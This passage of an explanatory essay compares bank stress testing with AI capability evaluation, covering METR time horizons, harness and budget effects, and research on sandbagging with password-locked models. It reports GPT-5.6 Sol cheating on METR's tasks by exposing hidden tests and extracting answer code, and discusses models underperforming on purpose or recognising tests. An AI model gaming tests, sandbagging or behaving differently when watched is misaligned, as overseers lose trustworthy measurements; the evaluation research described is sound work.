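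Now suppose depositors want another $10. The bank has only loans left, and buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar for a quick sale. It has to sell loans worth $12.50 to raise the $10. That leaves it owning $67.50 and owing $60, so its capital has dropped to $7.50. The withdrawals caused this loss only because they forced the bank to sell assets below the value in its accounts.

SVB was in this position, and selling a small part of its $91 billion of held-to-maturity securities would have exposed the whole $15 billion loss. A bank that sells some of these securities must generally move the rest to the available-for-sale category and record them at market value, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. As customers withdrew deposits during 2022 and early 2023, SVB sold its available-for-sale securities instead. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold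 $21 billion of them at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and that it wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital.

On its year-end figures, SVB would still have had a CET1 ratio of about 10.5 percent after that loss. But most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that knew one another and shared the same investors. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB's managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The two sums came to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008. California's banking regulator closed SVB on March 10.

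Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses gave depositors reason to doubt that it could repay everyone, and their withdrawals turned those losses into realised ones. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also blames the bank's managers for poorly explaining their plan to raise capital.

### Whether a supervisory test would have caught SVB

SVB never took the Fed's stress test. It became large enough in 2021, but a transition period delayed its first test until 2024. Under the pre-2019 rules, it would have taken the test every year starting in 2020.

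An earlier test might not have caught the problem. Falling interest rates in the Fed's 2026 scenario raise the value of banks' bonds, so a similar scenario would have made SVB look safer. To find the weakness, the Fed would have had to assume rising rates, count the losses on held-to-maturity securities, and consider what would happen if depositors left. The Federal Reserve argues that the old rules would also have required SVB to run its own tests, with scenarios based on its particular weaknesses, which might have helped it notice them.

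A different kind of test did detect the danger. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover its projected withdrawals over 30 days of stress. It repeatedly failed its own version of this test, and by the end of August it was about $18 billion short, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The managers arranged some extra borrowing. In October they also changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the projected need for cash by about $13 billion but did not increase the amount the bank could pay out. In April, when a measure of interest-rate risk exceeded the bank's own limit, they had similarly reduced the measured risk by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer.

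The Fed's supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to examine them in 2023. Their preliminary view was that SVB had not justified one of its main assumptions, that many withdrawals would come only after the first 30 days. The bank failed before they had finished. Customers withdrew more than twice the shortfall in its 30-day test in a single day, so even the original assumptions were probably too mild.

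### How far two models can disagree

Morgan Stanley's dispute with the Fed gives some idea of how far a regulator and a bank can disagree about the same bank and scenario. The corrections that the Fed accepted cut the bank's required buffer by about a sixth. Morgan Stanley wanted a lower requirement, so its own calculation presumably differed from the Fed's original one by more than that.

The mortgage companies offer a fuller comparison, although here the alternative models come from researchers rather than the companies. Frame and colleagues ran three versions of the model on OFHEO's own scenario to calculate the capital needed for the 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees was 45 cents for every $100. The dollar totals in the table are rough conversions that assume these loans made up three-quarters of the $5.2 trillion.

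| Model | Capital needed per $100 of mortgages, third quarter of 2008 | Approximate total | First quarter above the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | $0.51 | $20 billion | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | $1.70 | $66 billion | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | $3.70 | $144 billion | Second quarter of 2007 |

The highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, for the same loans and the same hypothetical recession. In the calmer years until 2006, the original and the re-estimated version differed by between one and three percentage points in the share of loans they predicted would default over ten years. The gap had grown to about six points by the end of 2008, when the regulator most needed an accurate answer.

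The house-price scenario also mattered. With the actual path of house prices, OFHEO's original model would have required more capital than the legal minimum in the fourth quarter of 2007, three quarters earlier than with OFHEO's own scenario. The best model, run with actual prices, would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. It's less clear what OFHEO could have done with that warning. The companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly or buy fewer mortgages, and Frame and colleagues point out that the resulting shortage of credit might have made the crisis worse.

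A bank's losses depend not only on its recorded positions but also on how borrowers behave, what the regulator assumes about the economy and which losses the rules count. But because the calculation has separate steps, someone can change one afterwards and see how much of the error it explains. Frame and colleagues did this with OFHEO's parameters and its house prices, and the Fed did it with SVB's available-for-sale securities. The run on SVB is harder to analyze this way because the capital calculation had no step for depositors leaving.

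## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: one model, several scores

The rival calculations for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at least started from the same mortgages. An AI tester has to produce the starting data by running the model, and the rule for scoring its attempts, the harness, the computing budget, and chance can all change the score even when the model stays the same. Testers have published several scores each for two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so these effects can be examined one at a time.

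### The 50 percent time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. It pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

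METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

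Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the observed passes and failures. If a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, its chance of completing an 8-hour task is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. For a 2-hour task the chance is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80 percent, and for a 32-hour task it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

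The smooth curve does not show how unevenly a model performs on tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

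### Three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

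METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also inflates the estimate if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

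The long tasks matter so much because the suite has none over 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50 percent within the data, and the horizon depends on where the curve crosses 50 percent beyond that range. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

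The choice of curve also matters, even for a model that has not cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon dropped to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so it fell to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so a strictly better set of results produced a lower score.

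METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help with the first of these problems, extrapolation, but not with deciding how to count an attempt that cheated. In METR's account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

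### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based computer games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 in which Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent on one harness and 99.9 percent on the other.

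The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. As a game goes on, the model can carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. In addition to notes, it preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

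The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 98.6 percent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent. It therefore did far better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

A larger budget does not explain the gap, because the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent run about $26,000. In the cases that Astra solved on both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens on the Provider Adapter. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers measure how much text a model reads and writes.)

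News coverage soon mixed up the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations made a large difference to its score. Astra is clearly much better than Sol at these games, but the popular comparison exaggerated the improvement.

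Changing the test software does not always have such a large effect. In January 2026 METR switched evaluation software and revised its tasks at the same time, and the new horizons for 14 models generally fell within the earlier intervals (METR, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive because a player has to remember what it learned many moves ago.

### Sixty-eight open problems and a $300 limit

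The research organisation Epoch AI has tested Astra on unsolved mathematics problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes scoring much less ambiguous than in METR's test of Sol.

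Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two of the 68, a score of 3 percent, and four other models solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
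| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

An accident in the main run shows how much the spending limit matters. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated Astra's spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the unsuccessful attempts therefore ran until they had spent about $550. Astra also solved problem 1 during this run, but Epoch excluded the solution because it cost $405, more than the $300 allowed.

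Astra's two counted solutions cost $218 and $247. The same run would have scored zero with a limit of $200, two with $300, and three with $500. This is only a rough calculation, because Astra could see its remaining budget and might have worked differently under another limit.

Spending more did not solve most of the problems. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the main run. Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, it completed between two and five attempts on 56, for a total of 172 attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems anywhere had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. That figure includes other models and methods, so we can't infer from it how many Astra could have solved with more money.

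### How scores rise with the budget

In a more systematic study of budgets by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. On a sample of 12 hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average success rate by 11.7 percentage points. On a set of difficult academic questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On a medical benchmark, a similarly large increase added almost nothing.

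The results on computer security are more relevant to serious harm. The researchers used 71 capture-the-flag exercises and let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. All ten models' scores were still rising at that limit, so the test did not find the highest score any of them could reach.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using an 80 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite, as described in May 2026, took people only 12 hours.

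The budget affects the horizon so much because tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens. A small budget therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, and a model has to complete those tasks to show a long horizon. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

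*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase in the budget added less than the one before. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found less benefit from large budgets. Long attempts reached a plateau, and making many separate attempts was of limited use if the model could not tell which of its answers was right.

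That last obstacle is smaller when success is easy to recognise. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, and a person breaking into a computer knows whether they got in. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to the academic questions. The extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. Someone growing a virus in a laboratory might wait days to learn whether a step had worked, so larger budgets may help less there than in hacking.

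### What a statistical interval leaves out

Results vary even when a tester keeps everything the same, because a model generates text partly at random and may start with a useful idea in one attempt but not in another. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, although Epoch's changes to the set-up may account for some of that difference.

Testers estimate this kind of variation with a method called the bootstrap. METR randomly draws a new set of results from the ones it recorded. It draws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and it can draw the same item more than once. It calculates the time horizon from the new set and repeats the process many times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons. Because METR redraws the tasks as well as the attempts, the interval also reflects the luck of which tasks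 are in the suite.

METR cannot use the bootstrap to estimate what would have happened under other conditions, because the bootstrap only redraws from the results METR already has. If METR marked every cheating attempt as a failure, those attempts are failures in every redrawn set. If all the attempts used one harness and stopped at the same budget, the same is true of every redrawn set. The interval for Sol can therefore run from 5 to 40 hours even though a different scoring rule gives more than 270 hours.

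METR also treats the human times as exact when it computes its interval. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the people METR hired were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

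To calculate an interval that also covers the other sources of spread, a tester would have to run many harnesses and budgets and decide how often each should appear, and there is no natural answer. With tasks, it at least makes sense to ask how the score would change with another set of similar ones. People who want to misuse a model look for a harness that works rather than picking one at random, so the average over all harnesses would be the wrong number even if somebody could calculate it.

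### Comparable scores and determined users

One reply is that a test need not find a model's highest score. If testers use the same harness, budget and scoring rule for every model, they can see which model is better and how quickly models are improving. The Federal Reserve applies one scenario to all banks for a similar reason. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare companies, and Epoch counts only single attempts within $300. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

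Good evidence supports part of this reply. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time of horizons never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that makes every horizon twice as long does not affect how fast they grow.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. Suppose an older and a newer model both solve 40 percent of a set of tasks with a small budget, but with a large one the older model solves 45 percent and the newer one 70 percent. A test with the small budget would rate them as equal. In AISI's data, the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore be misleading about both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

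The larger problem is that capability thresholds are about what somebody could do with a model. A criminal would choose the harness and budget that got the most out of the model, whereas nobody designs a recession to do one particular bank as much damage as possible. They could also try again after every failure and spend more than $300. Although a valid success in a test shows that the model can do the task, a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions.

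Best-effort elicitation is meant to address this by letting testers use whatever works. But its results depend on the testers' skill and are hard to compare between models. It also has no obvious stopping point and may still miss an ability that nobody thinks to look for. A developer still needs this kind of test to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, but a fixed protocol is better for tracking progress.

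McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets. Scores at the low end indicate what a person with little money could do, and scores at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could do. But users can afford larger budgets as prices fall, so a test budget that is generous for a lone criminal this year may be too small next year. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that testers should state how they search for answers, when they stop, and how they calculate uncertainty, since the score depends on the whole procedure.

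AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. This would catch many tests that stop too early, but Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that it would not catch a poor harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent with medium reasoning, and 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7 percent at the three higher settings. Because the gains were shrinking, a tester with only these results could reasonably have concluded that Astra's limit was not far above 63 percent. On the other harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent without reasoning.

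## Models with a known hidden ability: what a test can fail to find

Testers saw how good Astra was at the ARC-AGI-3 games only because they tried a second harness. They cannot tell how many other abilities would appear with a prompt, a tool or a little extra training that nobody has tried. To study the problem, researchers have built models with a known ability, trained them not to show it, and checked which methods bring it out.

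### Why nobody can list a model's abilities

When a bank lends someone $200,000, it signs a contract and pays out the money, and both steps leave a record of its exposure. A model acquires its abilities during training without any such transaction, so its developer has no comparable record of what the model can do.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to a representative set of requests. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit the ability, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French dictionary. To show that a model does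 not possess an ability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

A latent capability is an ability that tests have not yet shown, but that a model already has or could be given with little effort. Sometimes the testers never checked for it. For example, a set of written chemistry questions will not show what a model can do when connected to laboratory equipment that synthesises chemicals. More tests would help in such cases, provided someone thinks of them.

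Other abilities appear only with better tools or light further training. Even a tester who asks the right question can miss an ability that a later user brings out with a method the tester did not have.

A model may also perform worse in a test than it can elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. It could also result from careless training, or from a model recognising a test and behaving differently. Asking more questions of the same kind will not reveal sandbagging, because the model will underperform on those too.

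### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure what a model was able to do by using the password, and they then tried to recover the same performance without it. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

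The most effective method was fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

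The method worked less well with poor examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities because a tester may have no good examples. If a model could design something that no human expert can, nobody could write the demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for cyber and weapons-related abilities after training it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their own findings weaken the conclusions from such tests.

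A tester without good examples can sometimes still recognise good answers and train the model on them. In one version of this approach, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on its 64 best answers, and they repeated the process 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated produced hardly any correct answers to train on.

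Fine-tuning may also recover the ability more easily in these models than it would a naturally hidden one, because the researchers had recently trained the ability in and then covered it with a simple rule. In an experiment with tiny models, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that received it afterwards.

### From The Elicitation Game to the newest follow-up

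Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they used models with a stronger protection called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts on a forbidden subject. They tried prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, in which the tester changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked, and they recommended it.

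Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisited the failure of steering. At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The researchers find the direction v in which this point differs between honest and underperforming answers. Earlier steering pushed the point some distance in that direction. Le and colleagues instead set its position along the direction to the value t* that it has in honest answers:

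new state = h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the original state and h·v is its position along v. The first subtraction removes that position, and the last term replaces it with the honest one.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between locked and honest performance that the alteration recovers. If a locked model answers 25 percent of questions correctly, an honest one 85 percent, and the altered one 82 percent, the recovery is 57/60, or 95 percent. On multiple-choice questions, recovery was between 94 and 101 percent in all eleven password-locked models, about as good as fine-tuning.

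A smaller push fails when it stops short of the threshold at which performance jumps, as it did in one of these models. The model's position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked, and performance jumped at roughly 31, about 61 percent of the way between them. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26 percent of the performance gap. A tester who saw that result could easily have concluded that the model had little hidden ability left to find.

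The method also worked on some of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Le and colleagues recovered 99 and 94 percent of the gap in two versions of Mistral-7B, but 44 percent in Gemma-2-9B. For programming, the method worked on three models that specialise in code but was fragile on a general one. It restored no coherent answers on the circuit-broken model.

It is also limited as an audit tool because the tester needs a few examples of the same model answering honestly to find the honest position. An auditor who does not know whether a model is hiding anything may not have them. The direction also depends on how the model was made to underperform, so one found in a password-locked model does not transfer to a model prompted to underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that interventions of this kind require access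 to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and a tester with that access could already use fine-tuning.

### A blind test that included innocent models

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew that every locked model had a hidden ability. An auditor does not know whether a model has one, and may miss a real hidden ability or see signs of one where there is none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested for both mistakes.

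One team prepared five models, two of which had a hidden ability. Some of the five also had odd habits that did not affect their scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were. It had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them. For its judgment of a model to count as correct, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to an underperforming model and at most 50 percent to any other model.

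| Model | Hidden ability? | Team's estimate before training | Team's estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Before it could use training, it concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It was highly suspicious of Yew, which was merely a weak model with extra layers that did nothing. Having expected Yew to be more capable, the team interpreted ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones. (It may also have exaggerated its confidence to meet the game's requirements.)

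The team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probes generalised poorly from one type of deception to another.

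As in the earlier experiments, training on a single correct example of the right task restored both models' hidden performance. The team missed Oak in the second phase because it had no time to do this training for the capture-the-flag exercises, the only task on which Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement cannot have come from removing the lock.

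Fine-tuning also improved some models that had no hidden ability. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it. Most models scored nearly 100 percent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence. An auditor who sees a score rise after training therefore cannot easily tell whether the training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one.

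A developer deciding on safeguards may not need to know whether a model had a dangerous ability before training if one example is enough to make it dangerous. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it doesn't detect sandbagging reliably. They tested only ten models, including those in a practice round, with one team of auditors, so they cannot estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

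### Models that recognise a test

Researchers trained these models to underperform. Before underperforming on a test, an ordinary model would have to recognise that it was being tested, and recent models often show signs of doing so. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic reports that verbalised evaluation awareness is "significantly higher than in prior models". This means that the model writes, for example, that a situation looks like a test.

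A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding of modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and "limited effects on other evaluations". Anthropic's account of the experiment has a section on tests of biology knowledge, so the company was also looking at what the model knew.

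The finding suggests that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse somewhat more readily outside a test than in one, but it is not good evidence that the model was hiding an ability. Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that the model checks whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, and would do the same with a real user.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than other recent models did, but that another of Anthropic's measures gave the opposite result. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks could miss the cases that matter most.

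### How much a finished model can still gain

Even a model that always tries its best can become more capable after its developer has tested it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of these gains from published results. They wanted to compare improvements on very different tests, so they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement:

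Compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model / training compute actually used

Researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. The extra training took only about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training.

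Most of the improvements in the survey raised performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. GPT-4's training used an estimated $50 million of computing, so 1 percent would be $500,000, and the cheapest methods, at 0.01 percent, would cost $5,000. Many more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model.

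These figures are from 2023, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They used other people's results, mostly for techniques that had worked well enough to publish, and many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks. The measure also gives a common unit for ability but not for harm, because a model that does as well as one with five times the training compute is not five times as dangerous.

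In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. The gain was about tenfold on mathematics and science tests, but the plausible range ran from no gain to a hundredfold. Part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer rather than from the training itself. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

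*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of everyday research tasks and found that the gains from better harnesses did not shrink as models improved. Starace had predicted that they would, since a more capable model should need less help. On the harder tasks, the choice among three harnesses changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, more than it changed the scores of Anthropic's two smaller models. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the difference to 14 points. One harness also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

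The evidence since then is mixed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small, general change to an agent's instructions still improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results, though it used more tokens. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that developers now train models directly in the kind of work that harnesses used to organise, which would leave less for a harness to add.

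An older model can also score higher when newer models write better harnesses for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), harnesses written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores more than a harness it had written for itself. A developer who tests a model on its release date cannot try a harness that a later model will write. OFHEO's test similarly left out mortgages that lenders had not yet made.

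Davidson and colleagues suggest applying safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, leaving a margin they call a "safety buffer". It is hard to say how wide this margin should be when estimated gains range from nothing to a hundredfold.

### Undrawn credit lines

Banks' exposures include money they have promised but not yet lent. If a bank lets a company borrow up to $100 million whenever it likes, and the company has borrowed $40 million, the other $60 million is an undrawn credit line. Companies in trouble often borrow more before they default, as credit card customers do.

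To estimate how much the company will owe, the bank uses a conversion factor, the share of the undrawn amount that it expects the borrower to draw:

Exposure at default = amount drawn + conversion factor × amount undrawn

With the 65 percent in the Fed's 2026 model, the exposure is $40 million + 65% × $60 million, or $79 million. A bank can estimate that percentage from past defaults by comparing how much companies could still draw a year before they defaulted with how much of it they then drew. The estimate could be too low for the next recession, but the contract limits borrowing to $100 million, so the exposure cannot exceed $79 million by more than $21 million unless the bank agrees to lend more.

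The recovery rates in the experiments on locked models somewhat resemble conversion factors. When Le and colleagues recover 95 percent of a gap, they can calculate the gap because they know how well the model performs with the password. That known performance serves as the upper figure, as a credit limit does for a loan. For an ordinary model, nobody knows the upper figure, so nobody can calculate what 95 percent of the gap would be.

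Compute-equivalent gains measured on earlier models are an unreliable guide to how much a new model will improve, because they depended heavily on the task and the technique. A bank's contract with a borrower sets the credit limit, so the bank only has to estimate how much of the remaining credit will be drawn. No contract caps a model's next gain, so a tester would have to estimate both the limit and how much of it will be reached.

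Banks also have exposures that nobody can list, such as future lawsuits and frauds, and the Fed uses total assets as a rough guide to them. An AI regulator could similarly use training compute as a guide to a model's abilities, but Davidson and colleagues found that, for a small extra cost, a model can perform some tasks as well as one trained with 20 times the compute.

### What a clean result is worth

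Failing to rule out a dangerous hidden ability is not evidence that a model has one. Auditors who start from suspicion can accuse innocent models, as they initially did with all three in the blind test. If developers treated every untested possibility as real, no amount of testing could clear a model.

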